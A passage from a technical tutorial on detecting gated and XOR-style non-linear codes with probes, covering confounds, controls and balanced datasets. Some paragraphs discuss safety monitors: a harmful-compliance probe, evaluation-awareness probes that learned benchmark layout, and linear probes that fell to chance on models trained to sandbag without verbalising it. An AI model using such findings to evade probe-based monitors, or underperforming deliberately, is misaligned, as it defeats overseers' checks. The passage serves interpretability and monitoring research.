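5. Repeat with new random labels and directions at several values of δ, and count how often the AUC is clearly above chance.

For the last step, Hai and Li give the standard deviation of a chance AUC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative held-out texts:

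σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12·n₊·n₋))

With 100 held-out texts of each class, σ₀ is 0.041, and the AUC must reach about 0.567 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting the table's AUC of 0.516 for 10,000 training texts four times out of five would take about 8,500 held-out texts. The formula assumes a single held-out set. When Hai and Li ran their cross-validation on pure noise and treated five reshufflings of the same data as independent, they got false positives in 22% to 37% of runs instead of 5%.

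The strength δ should be realistic, since any probe will find a large enough feature. One way to set δ is to train a within-context probe on the planted feature and adjust δ until the probe's AUC matches that of linear probes on ordinary features in the same vectors. The planted directions should also have about as much variance as those features' directions. Otherwise, a within-context probe may read the feature easily by cancelling the variation around it, while an RBF kernel, which depends on raw distance, barely detects it. If the researcher suspects a particular gate that is already linearly readable, it is more realistic to use its real labels for g and add only δ·s·g·v.

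If the probe finds the planted feature in nearly every run but scores at chance on the real target, the network probably doesn't store the target in a code of that shape and strength. If it misses the planted feature too, its chance score on the real target is uninformative, and the researcher needs more texts, fewer dimensions or a more restricted probe, such as one with a single product. A probe that finds a planted feature behind one gate may still miss a feature behind two gates. Testing for that requires planting s·g₁·g₂ along with both gates, and the number of three-way products grows as d³.

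## What can make a non-linear probe succeed when the network has not stored the feature?

A flexible probe can score well on a feature that the network never computed, because the probe may be powerful enough to recover the feature from surface patterns. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, lists this among the explanations that a researcher must rule out before crediting a network with linguistic knowledge. The researcher's edits, labels or choice of texts can also produce a high score.

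### The probe computes the target from its ingredients

Suppose again that a network stores whether a text is a question (A) and whether it is in the past tense (B) as two unrelated features, each +1 or −1, along perpendicular directions u and v of length 1:

h = A·u + B·v

Since (u·h)(v·h) = A·B, which is −1 when exactly one of the features is true, a degree-2 probe scores perfectly on A XOR B even if the network never combined them. A neural-network probe needs only two hidden neurons. With the features written as 1 and 0,

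A XOR B = ReLU(A + B) − 2·ReLU(A + B − 1)

A non-linear probe can succeed by computing the feature itself from two others that the network has stored. The network's next layer could compute it just as easily. According to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), two neurons that take two cleanly stored features as input can make their AND and OR linearly readable, and XOR is OR minus AND. The probe's success therefore shows only that the combination would be easy to compute, as it would be for any pair of cleanly stored features.

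These activations are identical to those of a gated code. If we write g for A and s·g for B, the formula becomes g·u + s·g·v. No probe trained on the vectors can distinguish a network that stores past tense, which the probe then multiplies by sentence type, from one that stores s behind a gate. A researcher has to look at what the two factors mean. If linear probes for two familiar features match both factors, the probe probably computed the product itself. BlueDot's network passes this check because multiplying the food and sentiment labels could not have produced the country label. A classifier that predicted food and sentiment almost perfectly from a text's direction was still at chance on country.

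Subject-verb agreement and policy mismatch, two of the targets that Lee and Kondor tested on language models, both fail the check. The paper calls agreement a degree-2 target "by construction", and the two words never shared a sentence. Policy mismatch is true when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The classifier receives one score for the risk of the prompt and one for refusal in the response, and a product of the two raises the AUC from 0.906 to 0.976. Nothing in this result suggests that the model registers the mismatch itself. For a safety monitor, that hardly matters, since the operator wants to catch harmful compliance and doesn't care which system does the multiplication. (The linear score is high for an XOR, possibly because the model seldom refuses harmless requests, which would make one of the four combinations rare.)

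A non-linear probe can succeed by computing a feature from other information in the activations. One way to test for this is to train a second probe on the same activations to predict a different feature that could be computed from the same information. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) describes such a test for a model trained on computer programs. The probes predicted the program's intermediate states, but the model might have stored only the commands, and the probes might have worked out the states from them. The experimenters therefore changed what the commands mean, ran the programs again to get new states, and trained a new probe to predict those states from the original activations. If the activations hold only a record of the commands, the new probe should do as well as the old one.

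The equivalent for XOR is to train the same probe on the XORs of other pairs of features. Eight linearly stored features have 28 pairwise XORs, most of them useless to the network. If the probe does as well on all 28 as on the target, its score is not evidence that the network has stored the target in particular.

Probing a randomised copy of the network is a weaker check. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that non-linear probes clearly beat linear ones on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, but barely did so on a randomised network. Training must have made something available to the probe, but it could have been ingredients from which the probe computed the feature. A network can keep such ingredients even if they don't help with its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used datasets built so that a linguistic feature didn't help with the training task,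 and probes read that feature about equally well from networks trained on those datasets and from networks trained on the main dataset.

Even if a linear probe finds a direction for a combination of A and B, as it might if the network had computed that combination, the network may not have stored it as a feature. In the small network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), trained to compute ANDs of its inputs, a linear readout can also recover XORs, but the weights it needs are about 2.4 times as large as those for a single input. Commenters on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post by Marks, suggest that such directions can arise by accident, because a network may represent A slightly differently when B is also present. They also point out that computing the OR is enough for about 75% accuracy on an XOR, so a linear probe with that accuracy is weak evidence that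 the network has stored the XOR.

Editing the activations gives better evidence. If the network stores only A and B, flipping A·B requires flipping one of them, and the outputs that change should be those that depend on the flipped feature. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a probe can read information from a neuron the network does not use. Its example is a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One neuron holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the full sum and is the only one that feeds the output. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first neuron, yet changing that neuron has no effect on the answer.

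### The probe memorises

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random part-of-speech tag, which shows how high a probe could score by memorising. Each word keeps the same tag throughout the training and test data, so a probe that memorised every training word's tag would be right on those words in the test data and at chance on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control for probes that predict which word in a sentence a given word grammatically depends on. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to yourself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy on real grammar and 93.0% on the random rules, for a selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0% on real grammar and 82.4% on the random rules. The hidden-layer probe's three-point advantage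 on real grammar is therefore hard to attribute to the network.

Shrinking a probe is a useful way to test whether it relies on memorization. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their part-of-speech probe from 1,000 neurons to 10, accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 percentage points, while accuracy on random tags fell by about 12 points, to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and neurons during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it barely changed selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies.

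Selectivity has a weakness that was visible in the original results. The same linear probe was 5.4 points more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of a word is easier to read from the first layer. Control accuracy thus depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this directly by replacing the trained model with a random one, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it compared. Control tasks also ranked the paper's own method as the least selective, while its other experiments pointed the opposite way. Belinkov describes an alternative from Pimentel and colleagues, who degrade the activations instead of randomising the labels. They apply a function c to the activations and compute

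I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

where z is the target and I is mutual information. If c kept only the identity of each word, the difference would be what the activations add beyond it.

A control with random labels can show whether a probe memorizes only if something recurs between training and test. If every text is unique and has its own random label, all probes score at chance on held-out texts, whether or not they memorized the training set. Suppose instead that 2,000 texts draw on 20 country names and 20 other names. A flexible probe can memorize which 20 names are countries, so the control should give each name a random label and use it in every text where that name appears. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies the idea to positions in a model's chain of reasoning. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label. Another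 shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that a probe can learn the position's success rate but not which states succeed. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used more than position.

Holding out whole names tests for memorisation more directly. A probe that has memorised 20 countries should fail on texts about a twenty-first, but one that reads a stored "country" feature should still succeed. High selectivity does not rule out the ingredients problem. A probe with a single product term can memorise little, so it would score poorly on random labels, but it would still score perfectly on A XOR B by computing the XOR itself from A and B.

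### Linear removal leaves a remainder

Researchers often want to remove one variable's influence from the activations before probing for another. A common method is to predict each activation from the unwanted variable by linear regression and keep the residual, the part that the prediction misses. The residual is uncorrelated with the variable but can still determine it completely. Suppose the unwanted variable c takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often and the network stores c³. The best linear prediction of c³ is 3.4c, which leaves residuals of −1.2, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and 1.2. These are all different, so a non-linear probe can recover c from the residual.

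| c | Activation c³ | Residual c³ − 3.4c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −8 | −1.2 |
| −1 | −1 | +2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | −2.4 |
| +2 | +8 | +1.2 |

A linear probe can't predict c from the residual better than guessing c's average, but a decision tree can recover c exactly because the five residuals are all different.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) ran into this problem with networks that predict the properties of molecules. The paper used linear regression to remove a molecule's composition (the proportions of five elements and the number of atoms) from the activations, in order to see what they still contained about its shape. As a check, it tried to predict the average atomic mass from the residuals. Composition alone determines this quantity, so no probe could have predicted it if the removal had been complete. Ridge regression, a linear probe,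 had an R² of about −0.003 in every model. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. The paper gives the explanation listed in the table, that the linear regression removed only the linear part of composition and the trees rebuilt the target from what remained.

Steier calls the tree scores inflated and recommends using only linear probes after such a removal. The information that the trees found was in the residuals, but their scores don't show that the network stores composition in a non-linear code. The ridge score is no better as evidence about the network. The average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element proportions, so the regression had already removed exactly what a linear probe would use, and the ridge score would have been near zero for almost any network.

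If a linear probe can read the feature in the activations before any removal, then editing caused the gap between linear and non-linear probes on the residuals. Editing doesn't explain the gap for country in BlueDot's network, because the linear probe's AUC of 0.487, about chance, came from unedited activations.

Holding a variable fixed avoids the remainder altogether. Steier also compared 38,784 pairs of isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A linear classifier predicted which molecule in each pair had the larger gap between two electron energy levels. It was right in 66.5% to 94.6% of pairs, depending on the model, when it used the residuals. It was right in 52.5% for every model when it used the part of the activations that composition predicts. Steier counts this as chance because that part is identical for both molecules. Composition can't help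 the classifier within such a pair, even if the network encodes it nonlinearly.

### The label doesn't match the stored variable

A non-linear probe can succeed because its label is a non-linear function of another feature, which the network stores linearly. Suppose a network stores the year that a text describes along a single axis, and a dataset covers 1850 to 2000 evenly. If the target is "between 1900 and 1950", the "yes" and "no" texts both have an average year of 1925, so a linear probe scores at chance. A degree-2 probe that measures the distance from 1925 scores perfectly. This result looks like a magnitude code for the half-century, but the network may store only the year.

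Plotting the projection against the exact year, rather than the yes/no label, would distinguish a stored year from a genuine magnitude code. If the network stores the year, the projection rises steadily from 1850 to 2000. If it uses a magnitude code, the gate determines which side each "no" text falls on, so two "no" texts from the same year can lie at opposite ends.

XOR labels are also ambiguous because the relation is symmetrical. If C = A·B, with all three equal to ±1, then A = B·C and B = A·C. For example, when a statement is followed by the answer "true" or "false", the answer's correctness is, up to a flip of sign, the XOR of whether the statement is false and whether the answer is "false". One commenter on Marks's post makes the same point about methods that search for "truth" in such pairs: truth is formally an XOR there, but the model may treat it as a basic feature. If a network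 stores "the answer is correct" and "the answer is the word 'true'", a probe for "the statement holds" will need a product, while a probe for correctness will not. The best-known real case is Othello, where pieces become linearly readable when they are labelled by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by colour.

The remedy is to multiply the target by each candidate gate and train a linear probe on the new label. A large improvement suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new label is closer to what the network stores. In the simplified version of BlueDot's food axis, with values of ±1 and ±3, a linear probe for "exactly one of country and food" would have an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for country. Country is still the better description, because the network was trained to output it and edits to the distance from the centre changed that output. An ordinary language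 model isn't trained to output a known list of features, so the choice between labels depends more on finding out which one later layers respond to.

### The experimenter's data supply the gate

Datasets often combine texts from several sources, and this can create a gated pattern even if the network does not compute one. Suppose a researcher combines news reports and quiz questions, and the texts happen to differ in length as follows.

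| Source | Mentions a country? | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News | yes | long |
| News | no | short |
| Quiz | yes | short |
| Quiz | no | long |

If the network stores only length and source, each along its own direction, a linear probe for country scores at chance when the four rows are equally common. A degree-2 probe can multiply length by source and score perfectly, although the activations contain nothing about countries. Within-context probes would seem to confirm that the network stores country, because each succeeds within its own source and ranks texts in the reverse order in the other, as it would for a real gated feature. A weaker pattern has a smaller effect. If 80% of the texts follow the table, the degree-2 probe is right 80% of the time.

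Probes easily pick up markers of a text's source. Devbunova (2026) found this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, which tested claims that language models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages of similar length. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark-style questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them "evaluation", but it gave that label to none of the conversational test items. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone, without a benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe had evidently learned the layout.

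Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified every conversational test item. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model stores a prompt's purpose. All the conversational test items came from one dataset, MuTual, and the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe that detected MuTual text would have scored just as well. Training on all four combinations does not remove source markers if each combination has its own source.

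The same problem affects probes that try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. *Excess Separability* describes test sets in which the "seen" and "unseen" texts come from different dates, so a classifier with no access to the model can separate them by topic and style. One published probe had an AUC of 69.8 (chance is 50) on such a set. On data without a date difference, where the text had been deliberately added to training once or twice, the same method scored 54.0 and 51.9. The models also differed, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the date difference. A marker can also be text that states the target directly. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as a system prompt describing it, lowered AUCs by 8 to 38 points.

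A researcher can estimate how much of a probe's score such markers explain by training a classifier that never sees the activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares its linear probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. If the probe is non-linear, the classifier should be equally flexible. A linear classifier given length and source would score at chance on the news and quiz texts, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that these markers can't explain the probe's score. A classifier that can multiply the two would detect the problem. It should see only incidental properties such as length, template and source. If it saw the full text, it could always work out whether the text mentions a country, and the researcher would learn nothing about the probe from its success.

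Changing the texts is a more convincing test. If someone shortens the long texts and lengthens the short ones without adding or removing a country, a probe that relies on length will reverse its answers, while a probe that reads a stored country feature should keep them. Testing on a third source can also help, but failure there is ambiguous because a network might store the feature differently in different kinds of text.

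## How does a deconfounded dataset settle whether the non-linearity is genuine?

A researcher can rule out many of these false positives while building the dataset, by making the target statistically independent of all the other features that might stand in for it. For example, if a text's source, length and tense together give no clue as to whether it mentions a country, no probe, however flexible, can predict the country label from them. If a probe still succeeds on held-out texts, the activations must contain something about countries that those three features don't supply.

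Such a dataset is deconfounded, at least for the features the researcher thought of. Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings face the same problem, and some of their software handles part of it automatically. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)* describes a toolbox that enforces balanced designs by default. The paper's example experiment crosses three kinds of picture (famous faces, unknown faces and scrambled images) with three kinds of repetition.

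### Building the dataset

For a text dataset, the construction has five steps.

1. List the features that could predict the target or act as its gate, including incidental ones such as length, template and source.
2. Cross them with the target, so that every combination of values (a cell) contains the same number of texts.
3. Vary the wording within each cell, and use every template in every cell.
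4. Split the texts into training and test sets by group, so that paraphrases of a sentence and texts that share a name stay on the same side.
5. Check that the target matches no single feature, no AND, OR or XOR of two features, and, where the data allow, no combination of three.

Each added yes/no feature doubles the number of cells. Eight features, including the target, give 256 cells, so ten texts per cell means 2,560 texts. A researcher who starts from existing texts can discard extras from the larger cells, but the smallest cell then limits the size of the whole dataset, and any empty cell needs new texts.

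Writing the texts in pairs helps control for features that nobody listed. "They argued about Peru all evening" and "They argued about Picasso all evening" differ in one word, so the rest of the sentence is the same for both labels.

### Why pairwise balance is not enough

The news reports and quiz questions that produced a false positive earlier are balanced in every pair of features. Half of the news texts mention a country, half of the long texts do, and half of the news texts are long. Source and length together still determine whether a text mentions a country, because that label is their XOR. This dependence does not show up in a table of country against source or country against length.

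The same thing can happen with three features. Let A, B and C be independent, balanced features, each +1 or −1, and let the target be A·B·C. Multiplying the target by A leaves B·C, and multiplying it by A·B leaves C, both of which average zero. The target therefore agrees with each feature and each pairwise XOR in exactly half of the texts, although the three features together determine it. A researcher who halves the work by writing texts only for the cells where the product of all four features, including the target, is +1 creates this pattern by accident.

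The AND and OR checks turn out to be redundant. With values of ±1,

A AND B = (A + B + A·B − 1) / 2

A OR B = (A + B − A·B + 1) / 2

A balanced target that is uncorrelated with A, B and A·B is also uncorrelated with every Boolean function of A and B. Likewise, testing the products of up to three features covers every Boolean function of any three features. With seven features besides the target, this takes 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 tests. Testing all 127 products would show whether the target is independent of the seven features jointly.

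Whether it is enough to check pairs of features depends on the probe. It is enough for a degree-2 probe if the network stores each listed feature along its own direction, because the probe can then form only pairwise products. A neural-network or RBF probe can also use triples of features. So can a degree-2 probe if the network already stores the XOR of two features linearly, because the probe can multiply that XOR by a third feature.

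The solver who traced country to the food axis in BlueDot's puzzle data ran such a check by counting the texts with each combination of the country and food features.

| | No food | Food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No country | 368 | 386 |
| Country | 381 | 365 |

The two labels agree in 733 of the 1,500 texts, or 48.9%. If they were independent, the agreement would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so this result is consistent with independence. Before looking for a geometric explanation, the solver had also compared country with the AND, OR and XOR of all 21 pairs of the other features. The best match in these 63 tests was 0.512, so country is not a simple combination of two other labels, though the tests don't cover combinations of three.

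The matches are closer to one half than expected by chance. The spread of the 21 XOR matches is about 0.006, whereas it would be about 0.013 for 1,500 independently labelled texts. Either the solver ran this check on more texts than the table contains, or someone balanced the labels deliberately.

### Splitting by group

A probe can score well by recognising particular sentences or names if they appear in both training and test data. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) describe the same mistake in neuroscience in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*. They examined a public dataset of brain recordings from ten people who looked at 72 photographs in six categories, each shown 72 times. In 18 of the 19 papers on decoding the category from these recordings, models were tested on responses to photographs also used in training.

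Kilgallen and colleagues trained each model once and tested it twice, on new responses to familiar photographs and on responses to unfamiliar ones. They estimate that the published models' accuracies were 4.46% to 7.42% too high. They also assigned the photographs to invented categories with no meaningful difference between them, and every model could decode those too.

The overestimate grew by about 0.26% for every 1% of accuracy. If a degree-2 probe gains more from familiar names than a linear probe does, the leak will look like evidence of a non-linear code.

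Their remedy is to keep all responses to a photograph in the same cross-validation fold, give each fold the same mix of categories, and test on every photograph exactly once. For the country target, the equivalent is to hold out all examples of a name together.

### Scores below chance

Carefully balancing the dataset can push a linear probe's accuracy below chance. For country at layer L of the puzzle network, one solution reports a linear-probe accuracy of about 0.445, and *Solving the BlueDot puzzle* reports 0.43.

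*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which the accuracy is 0%. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two. The conditions have no effect, but the measurement is always 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
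| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The means of A and B are equal over all four runs, so a t-test finds no difference. If we hold out run 1 and train on the rest, the training means are 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the classifier learns that A is higher. In run 1 A is lower, so both predictions are wrong. Both predictions are also wrong in every other fold.

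Something similar affected Marks's probes for XORs in language models. A commenter on that post asked how probes on a model with shuffled weights could score below 50%. Marks answered that the dataset paired statements about cities with their negations, so a word like "India" was uncorrelated with truth overall. If the training set happened to contain more true statements about India than false ones, the test set had to contain more false ones.

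Keeping matched items together solves this. If each statement stays with its negation, "India" is uncorrelated with truth in both the training and test sets. In the four-run experiment, holding out one run of each order leaves training means of 15 for both conditions. A commenter on Marks's post suggested instead drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, from the full dataset. Some texts then appear in both sets.

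The puzzle's low scores could have the same cause. Suppose the activations of all 1,500 texts had exactly equal means for the two labels, and varied equally and independently in the 11 or so dimensions that are regularly active. After an 80/20 split, a linear probe would typically have a test accuracy of about 43%. This is similar to the puzzle's scores, but nobody has tested the explanation on the puzzle, and the solvers may have used a different number of texts. An easy check would be to vary the split. If the explanation is right, a larger training share should lower the score further, from about 47% with a 50/50 split to about 40% with a 90/10 split.

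Another possible cause is the threshold. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle* describes a linear probe's score of 0.32 as chance on a code built for its own network, in which positive texts lie on a ring and negative texts lie at its centre. If the classes are equally common, a line just to one side of the centre labels all the negatives and half of the positives correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Moving the line slightly to the other side mislabels all the negatives, and accuracy drops to 25%. AUC barely depends on such a shift. For country, the one reported AUC was 0.487, much nearer to chance than the accuracies, although it came from a different solver.

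Görgen and colleagues advise running the same analysis on data where the right answer is known. For probing, that means replacing each activation vector with the text's list of other labels while keeping the probe and the split unchanged. A degree-2 probe on these labels should score at chance. If it scores above chance, some pair of features predicts the target, and if it scores well below, the split is causing the error. They also recommend running the analysis on random data. A simpler statistical test can't replace these checks, since the t-test detected no problem in the experiment with 0% accuracy.

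### Two worked examples

In the first example, a confounded dataset hides a gated code. The network stores country (s) behind a gate g, as in the two-axis code, and stores past tense (c) along a third direction w:

h = s·g·v + g·u + c·w

Suppose the gate is balanced and independent of both tense and whether a text mentions a country, but 85% of the texts that mention a country are in the past tense and 85% of those that don't are in other tenses. The gated terms cancel in the pooled data, so a linear probe relies on tense alone. Its AUC is 0.85, which looks like the result of a noisy linear feature. Once tense is balanced across the two groups, the linear probe's AUC falls to 0.5, while a degree-2 probe's stays at 1.0.

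The researcher could have detected this by scoring the linear probe separately in each cell, without writing new texts. The probe would be right on every text where tense and country agree and wrong on all the rest.

In the second example, balancing the dataset removes the degree-2 probe's advantage. The network stores country along an ordinary direction, but with noise, so a linear probe has an AUC of 0.76. It also stores source and length cleanly, each along its own direction. In the original dataset, the XOR of source and length matches the country label in 80% of texts. A linear probe can't use this match, but a degree-2 probe can multiply source by length and combine the product with the weak linear signal, which gives it an AUC of 0.89. After balancing, the product no longer helps predict country, and the degree-2 probe does no better than the linear one.

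| Code and dataset | Linear | Degree-2 | Within-context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gated country, tense confounded | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gated country, balanced | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear country, source and length confounded | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Linear country, balanced | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The figures are AUCs for probes trained on plenty of data. The within-context probes use data with g fixed in the first pair of rows and source fixed in the second.

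Large drops like the first one occur in practice. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* compares ordinary evaluations with tests on models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it in their output. The linear probes' AUC fell from 0.89 in the ordinary evaluation to 0.51 on the specially trained models for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and from 0.74 to 0.58 for biased answers. The models changed along with the text, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. When a linear probe scores 0.51, a degree-2 probe is worth training, because the linear score can't show whether a gated code remains.

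### Reading the scores together

Balancing makes a linear score at chance much more informative. In the covariance formula from *LEACE*'s critics, He and colleagues, an association between target and gate can cancel a feature that is linearly stored in both contexts. Crossing the two features removes that term and gives both gate values equal weight, which leaves

Cov(h, s) = ½(c₊ + c₋)

where c₊ and c₋ are the covariances of the activations with the target within each context. The sum is zero only if c₊ = −c₋. If a linear probe is at chance on the balanced data and within-context probes succeed, the target's direction must therefore reverse with the gate.

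Each entry in the table below gives the linear, degree-2 and within-context scores, in that order.

| Before balancing | After balancing | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High, high, high | High, high, high | Linear storage |
| High, high, high | Chance, high, high | A gated or magnitude code, which a correlated feature hid |
| Middling, higher, higher | Middling, middling, middling | Linear storage with noise; the gain came from a combination of other features |
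| Chance, high, high | Chance, high, high | A gated or magnitude code |
| Chance, high, high | Chance, chance, chance | The dataset supplied the pattern, as with the news and quiz texts |
| Chance, chance, high | Above chance, above chance, high | Linear storage, which an association between target and gate cancelled |
| Chance, chance, high | Chance, chance, high | A gate that the vector doesn't contain, or too few texts for the degree-2 probe |
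| Chance, high, chance | Chance, high, chance | A non-linear code with a different gate from the one held fixed |
| Chance, chance, chance | Chance, chance, chance | No conclusion without a planted feature for comparison |

"Chance" in this table assumes that the probe could have detected a feature of realistic strength. Balancing often shrinks a dataset, and a degree-2 gain can vanish because the probe has too few examples left. A fair comparison uses a random subset of the original data, the same size as the balanced set.

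For country in BlueDot's network, whose labels were already balanced, the fourth row fits.

### The input embedding and an untrained copy

Balancing rules out explanations that involve the listed features, but the pattern may already have been in the input rather than created by the layer under study. Running the same probes on the input embedding tests for this possibility.

*A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) reports experiments on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. In the first, Leung trained linear probes on 144 prompts to tell sentences with positive adjectives from sentences with negative ones, then tested them on 48 prompts whose adjectives had not appeared in training. Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0, the input embedding, before the model had done any computation. Holding out adjectives did not prevent this, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful"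 have similar embeddings.

The second experiment crossed adjectives with negation, so that "wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts this label on its own. A linear probe trained on 192 prompts and tested on 64 scored 0.500 at the embedding.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
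| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With 64 test prompts, the standard deviation of a chance score is about 0.06, so the first clear rise is at layer 4. Leung concludes that the model builds a linearly readable form of the combined sentiment between layers 1 and 8, but adds that the result doesn't identify which components build it.

This design is suitable only for a linear probe. The label is an XOR of two listed features, so it fails the Boolean check, and a degree-2 probe could probably compute it at layer 0 by multiplying negation by the adjective's sentiment. Testing a claim about a non-linear code therefore requires running the non-linear probe on the embedding as well. If the probe does equally well there, its success at a later layer shows only that negation and sentiment are still present in the activations.

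Leung's shuffled-label control also shows why a control's own score is worth reporting. In the first experiment, the difference between real and shuffled accuracy peaked at 0.73. Real accuracy was 1.000, so the shuffled probe must have scored about 0.27. For a balanced label, the difference should exceed 0.5 only by luck or because the training and test data are dependent. Either is possible with only 48 test prompts built from the same templates.

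The other control is an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, run on the same texts. Random layers can preserve features and even make them easier to read, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. If the untrained copy gives the same three scores as the trained one, the pattern comes from the input and the architecture. In the puzzle, the natural control would randomise the five-layer classifier and keep the pretrained sentence encoder. If a linear probe could then read country at layer L, training must have removed the linear copy, as the solvers' layer-by-layer results already suggest.

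### Held-out combinations

A balanced dataset also lets a researcher test the probe on combinations of features it has never seen. For example, the researcher can leave every negative question about food out of training, whether or not it mentions a country, and test only on those questions. A probe that learned a separate rule for each template or cell should fail, while one that reads a shared code should do about as well as before.

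The held-out texts must include both values of the target. Suppose the researcher holds out only questions that mention a country. In the two-axis gated code, this removes one corner of the square from training, and a straight line can separate the remaining three correctly. The probe can then fit the training data without learning the product, so its failure on the missing corner would be weak evidence about the network.

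The reverse design shows which of two features a probe relies on. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trains classifiers on two classes, Spanish texts containing code and English prose, so that language and code predict the label equally well. It then tests them on Spanish prose and English texts containing code, where the two features disagree. One of the classifiers is a linear probe on a language model's activations. A researcher can use the same design to test whether a supposed country probe relies on country names or text length.

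Success in a new context is easier to over-interpret than failure. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* examines a common test in which a decoder is trained to distinguish two stimuli in one context and tested on them in others. In one analysis, a decoder was trained on brain scans to tell whether a striped pattern was at the top right or the bottom left. The stripes were at a single angle in training and at every angle in testing. Researchers usually take above-chance transfer as evidence that the brain area represents position in the same way at all angles, but the paper reports that the test produces false positives. Above-chance transfer needs only some overlap between the codes in the two contexts. A degree-2 probe that drops from 0.98 to 0.65 on new combinations has transferred, but much of what it learned was specific to the old ones.

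### What balancing can't settle

The dataset is balanced by design only for the features on the researcher's list. If s is country and g is the gate, a gated code looks the same as two ordinary features, g and t = s·g. Crossing country with the gate doesn't separate the two cases, because t is then balanced against both. If t has a meaning, such as past tense, and the researcher has listed it, the XOR check reveals that country equals t·g. If nobody thought of t, the dataset passes every check and the degree-2 probe still succeeds. The researcher then has to check whether the texts with t = +1 have anything in common.

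Some features can't be crossed with the target because the target implies them. English country names begin with a capital letter, so no properly written text mentions a country without containing a capitalised name. The best available design puts a capitalised name in every text, as in the sentences about Peru and Picasso. Picasso is a person, however, so the texts without a country also need to name rivers, companies and films, and some of the texts with a country need to mention a person.

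Balanced text can also differ from the text the network usually processes. Some cells require sentences that hardly anyone would write, such as a cheerful question that mentions a number, a colour, a food and a body part but no person. The network may process such sentences unusually, and a language model asked to write them may produce distinctive phrasing in those cells. Repeating the analysis on only the most natural cells checks for these problems.

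A balanced dataset has artificial proportions even if its sentences are natural. If a gate has one value in 90% of ordinary texts, a linear probe for the gated feature has an AUC of 0.90 on those texts and 0.50 on the balanced set. An engineer needs the AUC on ordinary texts to predict how well a monitor will work, but the AUC on the balanced set is the relevant one for studying how the network stores the feature.

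## Which ordinarily trained networks store features this way?

BlueDot may have trained its network specifically to hide country from linear probes, so we can't tell from the puzzle whether such codes arise without such training. Researchers have reported several candidates in networks trained only on an ordinary task. The closest match is disc colour in a network that predicts Othello moves. On occupied squares, a linear probe for colour does little better than chance. In the other cases, either a linear probe misses only part of the signal or the target is a relation between two tokens. A weighted sum could not express such a relation even if each token stored its own part linearly.

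### The colour of an Othello disc

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per token. As *Emergent World Representations* describes, its only training task was to predict a legal next move in 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves. In Othello, placing a disc flips every row of opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, so a disc can change colour many times. The network's input never includes the board, but its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time.

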